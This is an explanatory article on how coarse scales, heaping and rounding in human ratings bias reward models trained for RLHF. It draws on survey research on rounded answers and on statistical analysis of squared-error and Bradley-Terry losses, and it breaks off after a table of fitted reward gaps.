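# How coarse and rounded human ratings distort reward models

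## How human ratings become a reward model

A reward model gives a numerical score to any response to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its scores to tune a language model to make it more likely to produce the kinds of response people judged good. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

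The judgements come from annotators, who label model responses. An annotator may have a fine sense of how good a response is, but the form records only a rating from 1 to 5, or which of two responses is better. Often the lost detail just means that developers need more labels to learn the same thing. In other cases, it shifts the learned scores in a consistent direction, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not help. Little research connects rounding with reward models, so working out which case applies depends partly on inference from one field to the other.

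### From the annotator's screen to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences to train a reward model, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now only one part of training after pretraining, and AI judges supply many labels that people used to supply. The balance between human and AI labels in the newest models is unknown, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

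An annotator might compare two responses to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." Response A is correct but dry. Response B covers the same physics and adds a helpful comparison. The annotator finds both acceptable and B a little better. That judgement can go into a dataset in three common forms.

| Form | What the annotator enters | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rating, 1 to 5 | A score for each response on its own | A = 3, B = 3 |
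| Binary choice | The better response | B |
| Graded comparison, −3 to +3 | The better response, and by how much | +1 ("B slightly better") |

Some projects collect more than one kind of rating from the same person. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then compared the pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 much better) to +3 (response 2 much better). *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a similar order, in which annotators score each response alone on criteria such as factual grounding and safety before they see the candidates side by side.

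Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could not enter 0 on its seven-level scale, because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal ratings and make people look harder at small differences. The dataset still contains zeros because the team averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and rounded the result to the nearest whole number, so −1, −1 and +1 became 0. A zero in this dataset therefore means that annotators disagreed, whereas a zero on a form with an "about the same" button may mean that they saw no difference.

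The 3–3 tie is also consistent with the slight preference for B. Wang and colleagues point out that two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness while one is still preferable.

### The two basic training objectives

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. The reward gap is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels.

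With pointwise ratings, the natural loss is the squared error:

L = (r(x, y) − s)²

Here, s is the rating the annotator recorded. If several annotators rate the same response, the score that minimises the average loss is the mean of their ratings. Our single annotator gave both A and B a 3, so the best-fitting scores are both 3 and the reward gap is zero, even though the annotator slightly preferred B.

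With choices between two responses, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response over another is the logistic function of the reward gap. The corresponding loss for one labelled pair is:

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

"Chosen" is the response the annotator preferred, and "rejected" is the other one. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number z into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the annotator chose B over A. If the model scores both equally, its predicted probability that the annotator prefers B is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If it scores B higher by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores B lower by 2, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

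This loss uses only the sign of the label. A plain choice of B, a +1 and a +3 all make B the chosen response and produce the same loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the model's origin in binary comparisons, which leaves no systematic place for strength of preference. Alternative losses use that strength, but reducing graded labels to chosen and rejected is the most common practice, according to Lambert. Large datasets often merge some levels even before that step.

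Trained reward gaps vary in size with how reliably people agree on which response is better. If 70 of 100 annotators choose B, the gap that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss for that pair is log(70/30), about 0.85. If 95 choose B, it is about 2.9. If all 100 choose B, even if each finds it only very slightly better, the loss would drive the gap up without limit if nothing else constrained the model. In practice, the gap is constrained because the same parameters have to fit thousands of other pairs and developers usually pass through the data only once.

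The scores also mean different things under the two losses. Adding the same constant to every score does not change any Bradley–Terry probability, so only score differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful. Wang and colleagues found that their regression model's scores typically stayed within the 0-to-4 range of its training labels, while one of their Bradley–Terry models produced rewards from −33.5 to about 2.7 on a standard set of test responses.

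### From the score to the language model

In the last step, the language model generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty (the KL penalty) limits how far the model drifts from a frozen copy of the original. Wang and colleagues got their best results with the REINFORCE algorithm. They sampled four responses to each prompt and compared each one's reward with the average of the other three.

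Errors in the labels reach the language model through that comparison. If the reward model gives A and B equal scores, training does not favour the clearer explanation. If it ranks A above B, training makes the worse kind of explanation more common. This step can have a large effect. On Arena Hard, a benchmark judged by another language model, the model that Wang and colleagues started from scored 55.7, and their tuned version scored 85.0.

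### Coarse scales, heaping and random error

Latent quality is the unobserved, finer judgement behind a recorded rating. Suppose we could measure it on a scale from 0 to 100, and that our annotator privately places A at 47 and B at 53, and three more responses to the same prompt, C, D and E, at 58, 62 and 84. These numbers are invented.

| Response | Latent quality | Coarse scale (1 to 5) | Heaping (0 to 100, rounded to tens) | Random error (0 to 100) |
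|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 3 | 50 | 51 |
| B | 53 | 3 | 50 | 49 |
| C | 58 | 3 | 60 | 63 |
| D | 62 | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 84 | 5 | 80 | 81 |

A coarse scale permits only a few answers, so different judgements get the same label. The designer of the form imposes this limit. In the example, the recorded rating changes at 20, 40, 60 and 80 on the latent scale, and these points are called thresholds. A, B and C are all recorded as 3, although A and C are eleven points apart. C and D are only four points apart but get different ratings.

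Heaping occurs when annotators crowd their answers onto a few favoured values, such as multiples of ten, even though the scale allows finer answers. Here the annotator rounds every judgement to the nearest ten. A and B tie again, and C and D now tie too, although the five-point scale separated them.

With random error, the annotator uses the whole scale but judges a little too high or too low on a given day. No scores have merged, but A now ranks above B, and C above D. Averaging many ratings removes these errors if they are truly random. More ratings alone don't undo rounding, because an annotator who always arrives at 47 will always tick 3.

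Noise can sometimes restore part of the detail lost to rounding, though, if there are enough annotators. If judgements of a response varied around its latent quality with a standard deviation of 5 points, C, at 58, would cross the threshold at 60 and receive a 4 about a third of the time, and A, at 47, about once in 200 ratings. The share of 4s would then distinguish two responses that a perfectly consistent annotator would score the same.

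Real annotation data contain all three problems, which are not always easy to tell apart. The clearest evidence of random error comes from asking the same people twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. For pairs they had first marked "slightly better", they did so in 17 out of 29 cases, or 58.6%. The sample is small, with a standard error of about nine percentage points, but it suggests that the finest distinctions on a graded scale are the least repeatable.

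When ratings crowd onto a few values, the cause is harder to identify. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on training models to ask good research questions, annotators scored questions from 1 to 5, and more than 85% of the scores were a 1 or a 5. The annotators may have avoided the middle of the scale, or most of the questions may have been either very good or very bad. Spikes at round numbers on a fine scale more clearly come from the raters, since there is no reason for more responses to deserve exactly 70 than 69 or 71.

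Some ratings in this field use fine scales. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analyses ratings on a 100-point scale, where the difference between the two ratings in a pair has a standard deviation of roughly 15 points. An annotator who rounds both ratings to the nearest ten can change that difference by up to 10 points, which would not be negligible by comparison.

### What a rounded answer still tells us

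Statisticians treat rounding, heaping and grouping as forms of coarsening, which means reporting a set that contains the true value instead of the value itself. *Ignorability and Coarse Data* (Heitjan and Rubin, 1991) gives the general model, which also covers missing data, where the set contains every possible value.

For ratings, the set is normally an interval. Interval censoring means knowing only that a value lies between two bounds, and Van Buuren notes in *3.7 Other data types* that rounding produces exactly this kind of data. In our example, a rating of 3 means that latent quality is at least 40 and below 60. A graded comparison works the same way, except that the thresholds divide the difference between two responses. If "slightly better" covers differences of up to 10 points and "better" covers those from 10 to 30, then B's six-point lead over A is recorded as +1, and we know only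 that the lead is between 0 and 10.

Heaping makes the width of the interval itself uncertain. *Coarsened Data in Small Area Estimation* (Gardini and Mori, 2026) gives an example from an Italian health survey. A smoker who reports 10 cigarettes a day may have rounded to the nearest 1, 5 or 10, so the true average could lie between 9.5 and 10.5, between 7.5 and 12.5, or between 4.5 and 14.5, respectively. Someone who reports 3 can only have rounded to the nearest 1. An annotator's 50 on a 100-point scale, unlike a 53, is plausibly ambiguous in the same way.

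Annotators using a five-point scale all round to the same five categories, but this makes the scale safer only if they also share the thresholds between categories. Age bands and income brackets meet this condition because their bounds are printed on the form, whereas no form specifies the latent quality at which a 3 becomes a 4. We assumed thresholds at 40 and 60 in our example, but two annotators may well draw them in different places.

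### Lost data and bias

A simulation from epidemiology shows that coarse data can lose information without biasing an estimate. Becher, Sauerbrei and Becher (2026), in *Loss of power by degree of heaping in covariables*, generated a continuous risk factor with a known effect on a yes/no outcome, rounded it more and more coarsely, and estimated the effect each time. In one setting, with 250 people in each outcome group, the true coefficient was 0.020. Rounding to multiples of 5 left the estimate at 0.020, but rounding to multiples of 20 reduced it to 0.015, which is 25% too low. They then split the factor into two halves and assigned everyone the expected value for their half. The estimate returned to 0.020, but the average p-value rose from 0.108 to 0.186. Across their settings, this split was the coarsest record and lost the most information, leaving an effective sample of around 70% of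 the original.

Those figures do not transfer to reward models, because Becher and colleagues rounded a predictor, whereas a reward model has to predict the human rating itself. The effect of rounding also depends on the quantity being estimated. Bertarelli and Gardini (2026) observe in *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* that means can stay fairly accurate after rounding because upward and downward errors partly cancel, but the share of people above a cut-off can be very inaccurate when the cut-off is itself a favourite round number.

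The same cancellation may or may not occur when a reward model is trained on five-point ratings. Consider a case where adding a comparison to an explanation improves it by 4 points of latent quality. If explanations are spread evenly over the scale, the addition carries one in five of them over a threshold, so the mean rating rises by a fifth of a step, which equals 4 points. The average is correct, although many pairs show no change. If the explanations instead all start at 58, like C, every one moves up a full step, and the improvement looks five times as large as it is. Another change that lifts responses from 47 to 58 improves them by 11 points but leaves the rating at 3. A reward model that fits these ratings closely will rank the 4-point improvement above the 11-point one, and more ratings from the same annotator on the same scale will only reinforce the error.

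## How people round when asked for a number

The steps of a five-point scale are visible on the form, but heaping is harder to detect because each person chooses how far to round and rarely says so. Most of the evidence about these choices comes from surveys that ask people to make estimates about their own future or recall their own behaviour, not from studies of annotators.

### Percent-chance questions

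The Health and Retirement Study interviews Americans aged 50 and over every two years. Since 2002, each round of interviews has included 22 to 38 questions that respondents answer with a percent chance from 0 to 100, such as their chance of living to 75 or leaving an inheritance of at least $10,000.

Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, examined each person's answers to all of these questions in the 2006 wave. They found strong evidence of rounding, and its extent differed from person to person. A person's other answers help show how coarse a 50 is. The 50 probably covers a wide range if the other answers are all 0, 50 or 100, but it is probably close to exact if they include 35 and 62.

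Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, extended the analysis to all seven waves from 2002 to 2014, with between 16,000 and 20,400 people in each. For 2006, they sorted 17,191 respondents by the finest answer each one gave to any question:

| Finest answer given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| No numerical answer | 2.5% |
| Only 0 or 100 | 1.9% |
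| Only 0, 50 or 100 | 2.3% |
| Another multiple of 10 | 26.3% |
| A multiple of 5 but not of 10 | 51.3% |
| A value from 1 to 4 or 96 to 99 | 11.7% |
| Any other value, such as 37 | 3.9% |

About 82% of respondents gave only multiples of 5, on a scale that allows 101 different answers.

Respondents used some multiples of 5 much more than others. Across the seven waves, the question about living to 75 drew 56,497 answers, counting one per person per wave. Of these, 22% were exactly 50 and another 20% were 0 or 100. The values 25 and 75 together made up 8.2%, but 35, 45, 55 and 65 together made up only 1.0%. Some people apparently think in quarters, and Giustinelli and colleagues treat anyone who uses only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 as rounding to the nearest 25.

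Answers were also finer near the ends of the scale. Values that are not multiples of 5 made up 1.3% of the answers to the same question in the ranges 1–24 and 76–99, but only 0.1% between 26 and 74, although both regions contain forty such values. Since this could be because more people hold beliefs near the ends, the team also compared how each person answered in different parts of the scale, pooling the waves to get an average of 107 answers per person. Someone who answers 5, 30, 60 and 85, for example, appears to round to the nearest 5 near the ends and to the nearest 10 in the centre. About half of respondents gave finer answers near the ends, and only about 5% gave finer answers in the centre.

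The difference was largest for personal finances, where 61% of people rounded more finely near the ends, compared with 45% for personal health and 40% for the general economy. The method may explain part of this gap. Two fine answers in a region are enough to classify someone as a fine rounder there. People answered far more questions about finances than about health, often with values near 0 or 100, so they had more chances to give two fine answers near the ends.

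### How stable the habit is

Giustinelli and colleagues used the twelve questions that appeared in every wave to classify people in the same way each time. Between 2006 and 2008, 41% of respondents stayed in the same one of the seven categories, and 79% stayed or moved to a neighbouring one. Between 2002 and 2014, the figures were still 39% and 78%.

Two categories contain most of the sample, so many people would have stayed in the same category by chance, although the team calls this stability remarkable. Given the overall shares, if people's categories in 2006 and 2008 were unrelated, about 30% would have matched and about 70% would have landed in the same or a neighbouring category. People do have a rounding habit, but they follow it fairly loosely, at least on a measure where a single answer of 35 can move someone into a finer category.

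People with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less, in every subject area and in both parts of the scale. People over 80 rounded more than people in their fifties. In the journal version of the study, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) used answers from the 2016 wave to validate their method of inferring a person's rounding from earlier answers.

### Larger counts, coarser rounding

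Researchers can sometimes check a reported count against a record, whereas they can't check a percent chance against the belief behind it. In *Truth and memory*, Wang, Shiffman and colleagues (2012) analysed data from 236 smokers who recorded each cigarette in an electronic diary as they smoked it, for 16 days. On days 3, 8 and 15, they also visited a clinic and recalled how many they had smoked on each day since the previous visit. The recalled counts heaped at multiples of 10 and 20 (an American pack holds 20), but the diary counts showed almost no heaping. The heaping therefore came from how people reported their smoking, not from a habit of smoking exactly half a pack or a full one.

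The researchers modelled each recalled count in two stages. A smoker first remembers a number, which may be wrong, and then either reports it exactly or rounds it to the nearest 5, 10 or 20. Someone who remembers 14 would report 14, 15, 10 or 20, respectively. The chance of each option depends on the remembered number. In the fitted model, a typical smoker who remembers 22 cigarettes has a 28% chance of reporting that exact number and a 5% chance of rounding to the nearest 10. For one who remembers 36, those chances are 8% and 21%.

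The differences between people were even larger. By the same estimates, at a remembered count of 22, a smoker one standard deviation more prone to rounding than average rounds about 97% of the time, while one who is one standard deviation less prone rounds about 15% of the time. People also gave round numbers more often for earlier days. On one visit day, 48% gave a multiple of 5 for that day, compared with as many as 70% for days they had to recall.

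Within individuals, the daily diary count and the recalled count had a correlation of only 0.29. In the model, much of this mismatch comes from faulty memory rather than rounding, so knowing exactly how each smoker rounds would not remove the memory errors.

In another dataset, heavier smokers were also less likely to report their cigarette counts exactly. *Exposure Effects on Count Outcomes with Observational Data* (2022) estimates the chance of an exact report at 85% for people smoking fewer than 5 cigarettes a day, 64% for those smoking 5 to 14, and 21% for those smoking 15 or more. Assuming the same chance for everyone gave an estimate of 65%. *Sex, Lies and Self-Reported Counts* (Crawford, Weiss and Suchard, 2015) describes heaps at multiples of 5, then 10, and finally 50 or 100 as the numbers grow. It also allows for answers near a round number, as when someone with a true count of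 93 says 99 or 101.

### Why analysts cannot ignore this kind of rounding

If the decision to round were unrelated to the number being rounded, an analyst could replace each rounded answer with an interval and ignore how the rounding happened. Heitjan and Rubin call this condition coarsening at random, which requires every value inside an interval to have the same chance of producing that interval. Smokers' reports of how many cigarettes they smoke violate the condition because heavier smokers round more.

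Rounding can bias an average when some groups round more often than others. Suppose 100 people smoke 16 cigarettes a day and 100 smoke 24, and anyone who rounds says 20. If 20% of the lighter smokers and 60% of the heavier ones round, 80 people say 20, but they actually smoke 22 on average because 60 of them smoke 24. The mean of all 200 reports is 19.2, although the true mean is 20. Discarding the round answers increases the error, since the remaining 120 average 18.7. If 40% of each group had rounded, all of these averages would have been 20.

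How coarsely people round can depend on the value they are reporting, so a rounded answer can be evidence about that value beyond the interval it suggests. This dependence varies with the type of question. On percent-chance questions, many people round most coarsely in the centre of the scale. Likelihood models, bounds and imputation can account for such patterns, but all need some assumption about how people round.

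### Reasons for rounding

Manski and Molinari suggested two reasons why people round. A person may believe the chance is 47% and say 50 to keep the answer simple, or may have only a range in mind and use a round number to convey that vagueness. Some psychologists also suspect that people say 50 when they mean "don't know".

To separate these explanations, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (*Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, 2019) added follow-up questions to the 2016 wave of the Health and Retirement Study. They asked people for the percent chance that they would develop dementia, and then whether that answer was exact or rounded. People who said they had rounded could then give an exact number or a range. Of 1,255 respondents, 35% called their first answer exact, 14% said they had rounded and then gave an exact number, and 47% gave a range or said they were unsure of the chances. The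 median range was 20 points wide, and a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide.

Some people therefore round because their beliefs are vague, and others round to simplify their answer. Vague beliefs were about three times as common. Asking about dementia may exaggerate the difference, though. The team chose the topic partly because healthy people have little information about their own risk, and people might give fewer ranges if the answer were more familiar to them.

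The results give little support to the idea that 50 means "don't know". Among people who first said 50, 48% then gave a range, hardly more than in the whole sample, and their ranges were no wider than other people's. Among people who said 0, 73% called that answer exact.

Even so, an answer of 50 can be very coarse. Gouret (2015) argues in *What can we learn from the fifties?* that some 50s are uninformative and that taking them all at face value biases aggregate statistics. In a later analysis of several survey questions, *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, Gouret (2016) classified most 50s and many other multiples of 10 as gross rounding. A respondent who rounds heavily to 50 may still have some idea of the answer.

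Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, asked people directly why they had rounded. Their data come from a July 2024 household survey by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, in which respondents divided 100 percentage points among possible ranges of inflation over the next year. Of 2,972 households, 92% used only multiples of 5. The survey then asked those who had given at least one multiple of 5 for their main reason, and 2,174 replied:

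| Main reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The rounded values are my actual expectations | 41.1% |
| I wanted to simplify my answer | 24.1% |
| I was uncertain about my answer | 14.2% |
| I wanted to save time | 6.6% |
| Another reason | 4.1% |
| I am not familiar with the concept of probability | 3.7% |
| I would have preferred not to answer | 3.6% |
| I am not familiar with the concept of inflation | 2.6% |

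Few people said they rounded because they were uncertain, but households that gave a round point forecast for inflation also spread their probabilities more widely, a sign of greater uncertainty. Households that named uncertainty as their reason were no more uncertain by this measure than those that named something else. Dovern and Glas acknowledge that people may not know why they round, or may justify the number afterwards. The task may also have encouraged round numbers, since the probabilities had to add up to 100.

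Laboratory evidence is better suited to showing cause. In *Uncertainty causes rounding*, Ruud, Schunk and Winter (2013) varied the difficulty of a colour-detection task to make participants more or less sure of their answers. Participants rounded more when they were less sure. The German replies are compatible with this result if people round when they are unsure but don't recognise that as the reason. Dovern (2026) registered a randomised trial to test the effect on inflation forecasts, which gives respondents different information to change how uncertain they are.

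Experts may behave differently from households. Dovern and Glas cite earlier researchers who found that professional forecasters who rounded more were less uncertain. Those researchers attributed this to heavier use of personal judgement and to overconfidence.

There is less evidence on how effort affects rounding. In *Video in Survey Interviews*, more people rounded at least once when a live interviewer questioned them by video than when they filled in a web survey. A waiting interviewer may discourage people from working out an exact answer, but the two formats differ in other ways.

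### Measuring heaping

Demographers use Whipple's index to measure heaping in reported ages. It counts how many people between 23 and 62 report an age ending in 0 or 5:

Whipple's index = 500 × (people reporting an age ending in 0 or 5) / (all people in the age range)

The range contains 40 ages, and 8 of them end in 0 or 5. If people have no preference for those 8 ages, about a fifth will report one of them and the index will be about 100. If everyone reports one of them, the index will be 500. If 560 of 2,000 people do, the index will be 500 × 560/2,000 = 140. The United Nations classes data with an index below 105 as highly accurate and data with an index between 125 and 175 as rough.

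A similar count would work for scores from 0 to 100. The range from 3 to 97 contains 95 values, and 19 of them are multiples of 5, so the index would be 500 times the share of scores in that range that are multiples of 5. The range leaves out 0 and 100 because an annotator may choose them for a response that really is worthless or perfect. By this measure, the answers about living to 75 would score above 490. Researchers already examine final digits outside age data. *Does survey mode matter?* reports that 64% of the crop amounts given by Indian farmers ended in 0 or 5, which corresponds to an index of 320.

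The index counts only numbers ending in 0 or 5, so it can miss other kinds of heaping. Reported ages among Han Chinese, for example, cluster at ages that correspond to favoured animal years in a 12-year cycle. A high index also doesn't prove that annotators rounded, because a program that converts five-point ratings into 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 would produce an index of 500 by itself.

An average over a whole dataset also hides differences between annotators. An index of 300 could mean that every annotator rounds to the nearest 5 half the time, or that half of them always do and the rest never do. Calculating the index for each annotator would distinguish the two cases, and comparing the middle of the scale with the ends would show whether rounding depends on the score.

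### From respondents to annotators

Personal rounding habits are the finding most likely to carry over to annotators. If respondents keep some of these habits across questions and years, annotators may well keep theirs across prompts. A 70 from someone who uses only multiples of 10 would then be weaker evidence than a 70 from someone who uses the whole scale. Uncertainty probably has the same effect on annotators, who would then give their coarsest scores to the responses they find hardest to judge.

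*Capturing richer information* points out that people may pick the midpoint of a rating scale either because they are neutral or because they don't know. On a five-point scale, both answers are recorded as a 3, so a reward model trained on them would treat them the same.

Rounding may not vary with the value in quality ratings the way it does in percent-chance answers and cigarette counts. On a percent-chance scale, 0 means impossible, 100 means certain, and a 2% risk is twice a 1% risk, so people have a reason to be precise near the ends. The difference between quality scores of 98 and 99 has no comparable meaning. Larger numbers of cigarettes are harder to count from memory, but a response that deserves 90 is not necessarily harder to score than one that deserves 20.

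Evaluations also have no equivalent of the smokers' diary. A person smoked 17 cigarettes whether or not they remember it, but an annotator who scores a response 70 may have no finer judgement in mind. Many German households similarly said their round numbers were what they really expected. In that case, latent quality is partly a modelling assumption, and two equal scores may accurately record what the annotator thinks.

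One advantage of studying annotators is that they produce a lot of data. The Health and Retirement Study took up to twelve years to collect an average of 107 percent-chance answers from each person. An annotator can score that many responses in a single project, which may be enough to estimate how that annotator rounds.

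## How rounded labels bias the learned reward

Statisticians have worked out when rounding errors cancel in an average. Their results apply quite directly to reward models trained on pointwise ratings, because minimizing squared error moves each score towards the average rating. Labels that represent preference probabilities need a separate argument, since a small error in a probability can produce a very large error in the reward gap.

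### Gaps between pointwise ratings

Suppose an annotator rates responses on a five-point scale by rounding each one's latent quality to the nearest whole number. Responses at 2.6 and 3.4 both receive a 3, so a gap of 0.8 disappears. Responses at 3.4 and 3.6 receive a 3 and a 4, so a gap of 0.2 becomes 1. A reward model that fits these ratings learns both distorted gaps.

Rounding moves each rating by at most half a step, so it can change the gap between two ratings by up to a full step in either direction. When the true gap is smaller than one step, the recorded gap is 1 step if a rounding threshold falls between the two true ratings and 0 otherwise. These errors average out over pairs whose true ratings are spread evenly between thresholds, but not for a type of response whose true ratings always fall near the same point.

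The ends of the scale cause a different error. The last threshold is at 4.5, and everything above it receives a 5, including a good response at 5 and an excellent one at 6. Because latent quality can exceed the highest rating, the error can be larger than half a step, and an excellent response is always rated too low. At the bottom of the scale, bad and terrible responses both receive a 1.

### When averaging removes the error

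Now let many annotators rate the same response. Their judgements vary around its latent quality, and each annotator rounds before answering. Let s stand for the standard deviation of these judgements, in steps of the scale. An (2021), in *Sample variance of rounded variables*, gives an exact formula for the mean of rounded measurements that follow a normal distribution. Its largest term is:

bias ≈ −(1/π) · sin(2πd) · exp(−2π²s²)

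Here, d is the latent quality minus the nearest whole number, for example 0.25 for a response at 3.25 and −0.4 for one at 2.6. A sine never exceeds 1, so away from the ends of the scale the bias is at most about (1/π) exp(−2π²s²). This bound is 0.145 of a step at s = 0.2, 0.002 at s = 0.5, and less than a billionth at s = 1.

Applied to the three pairs above, the same normal model gives these average recorded gaps:

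| Latent quality of the pair | True gap | No disagreement (s = 0) | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 and 3.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 3.4 and 3.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

When annotators disagree, the share who rate a response above a threshold indicates where it lies on the scale. If they all give it a 3, a hundred ratings locate it no more precisely than one.

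Even once the bias is gone, rounding still adds variance, which a developer can offset by collecting more ratings. An shows that, with enough spread, the variance of a rounded value is close to s² + 1/12, where s is the standard deviation before rounding. At s = 0.5, rounding raises the variance of a single rating from 0.25 to about 0.33, so a developer needs about a third more ratings for the same precision. At s = 1, the developer needs only about 8% more.

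In the last row of the table, unlike the others, disagreement of half a step restores only 16% of the gap between a good and an excellent response, because most annotators still give both a 5. Doubling the disagreement to a full step raises this to about 31%. Collecting more ratings makes the average more precise, but the average still converges to the wrong value.

### What counts as disagreement

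The bias depends on the shape of the disagreement as well as its size. An also works through the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal and so describes a group in which most people nearly agree and a few differ widely. An's formula then gives a bias of up to 0.05 of a step at s = 0.5, more than twenty times the bias under normal noise. Janson (2006), in *Rounding of continuous random variables and oscillatory asymptotics*, proves a general result that covers nearly any continuous distribution. In one of Janson's examples, judgements spread evenly over exactly one step leave no bias in the mean, wherever the latent quality lies.

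Differences in where annotators draw their thresholds can have the same benefit. An annotator whose thresholds are all 0.3 of a step higher than usual gives the same ratings as one with ordinary thresholds who judges every response 0.3 of a step lower. These differences help cancel the bias from rounding when strict and lenient annotators rate the same responses, but they add a new bias when strict annotators rate one kind of response and lenient annotators rate another.

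Variation in people's judgements can cancel the rounding error in their average rating, but much of the error can remain when they round to large units. Suppose judgements on a 100-point scale vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Rounding shifts the average by at most about 0.02 points if annotators round to the nearest 10, but by up to 3.6 points if they round to the nearest 25 and up to about 14 if they use only 0, 50 and 100. The survey and laboratory evidence suggests that people round more coarsely when they are less sure, but their judgements may also vary more, which would partly offset the larger rounding error.

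All of these results concern variation that occurs before rounding. If an annotator settles on a 3 and then ticks the wrong box, the mistake adds noise but no information about the latent quality.

Few datasets contain dozens of ratings of one response. A reward model instead averages across similar responses, because the same parameters score all of them. The relevant spread is then probably the variation between annotators plus the variation in latent quality among responses that the model cannot distinguish. This inference from the squared-error loss suggests that rounding biases the reward most where annotators agree closely and responses of one type have nearly the same quality.

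Some quality control may also discard useful information. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, for example, keeps only the three most similar labels for each pair. This reduces random error, but it also removes some of the disagreement that would show which side of a threshold a pair tends to fall on, and rounding the average removes more.

### Labels as probabilities

Reward models trained on comparisons need a different calculation, because they learn a gap from a probability. A soft label z between 0 and 1 states how probable it is that the first response is better. The Bradley–Terry loss extends to soft labels as follows, where g is the reward gap:

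L = −z log σ(g) − (1 − z) log σ(−g)

With z = 1 or z = 0, this is the ordinary loss for a binary choice. If a pair has many labels with an average of p, the loss is smallest when σ(g) = p, which gives:

g = log(p / (1 − p))

The fitted gap therefore depends on the average recorded label, whether or not that average matches what people prefer. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves more generally that Bradley–Terry training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the preference probabilities in the data. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

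For graded labels to have the right average, the expected value of the label must equal the true preference probability for every prompt and pair of responses (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*). This probability is the share of the whole population that prefers the first response. Individual labels can be far from that share as long as they average out to it.

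Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response and the form allows the answers "worse" (0), "same" (0.5) and "better" (1). An annotator who says "same" 40% of the time and "better" 60% of the time meets the condition, because the expected label is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. So does one who says "better" 80% of the time and "worse" 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that some way of labeling meets the condition whenever the range of permitted values includes the true probability, and that every such way is a mixture of ones that use only two values, as both of these do.

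Liu and colleagues call their assumption the "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The analogy supports the idea that individual errors can cancel, but it applies less well to rounding, which can push many people's answers in the same direction.

### Why finer labels help if they are unbiased

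Under this condition, the number of levels does not affect the reward model that unlimited data would produce. Liu and colleagues show that any two label systems that meet the condition have the same expected loss for every reward model, because the loss changes linearly with the label.

The advantage of finer labels appears in limited data. Liu and colleagues express it through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit pure chance. To calculate it, we give each of n training examples a random sign, ε = +1 or −1, and look for the model h whose losses best match the signs, with high losses on the positive examples and low losses on the negative ones. We then average the result over many random draws of the signs:

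Rademacher complexity = (1/n) · E[ max over h of Σ εᵢ · lossᵢ(h) ]

When this number is high, a low training loss is weaker evidence that the model will do well on new data. Strictly, the definition uses a supremum, or least upper bound, because there may be no single model that reaches a maximum.

The theorem compares two label systems in which the coarser label equals the finer one plus random noise that averages to zero. For example, a coin toss could decide whether each 0.75 becomes 0.5 or 1. Under this condition, the finer labels have the same or lower complexity. Binary labels are always at the coarse end of this ordering and the true probabilities at the fine end, so any graded system that meets the condition is at least as good as binary choice by this measure.

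The theorem does not quantify the improvement, but the variance of a single label gives a rough idea of its size. For the pair with a true probability of 0.8, an unbiased binary label has a variance of 0.16, and the three-level label in the example has a variance of 0.06. With five levels at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the variance falls to 0.01 if the annotator answers 0.75 four times out of five and 1 otherwise. It would take sixteen binary labels to estimate this probability as precisely as one such five-level label.

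### What happens when annotators choose the nearest label

Labels are unbiased, meaning their average equals the true probability, only if the annotator answers somewhat at random. People seem more likely to choose the label closest to what they think, in which case the average may not equal the true probability. Liu and colleagues do not calculate the effect of this rounding, and in their training experiment a program drew the labels so that they were unbiased. The consequences below are derived from their loss function and are not findings about real annotators.

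Suppose every annotator knows the true probability and picks the nearest permitted label.

| True probability | True gap | Fitted gap, three labels | Fitted gap, five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.847 | 0 | 1.099 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | no finite limit | 1.099 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | no finite limit | no finite limit |

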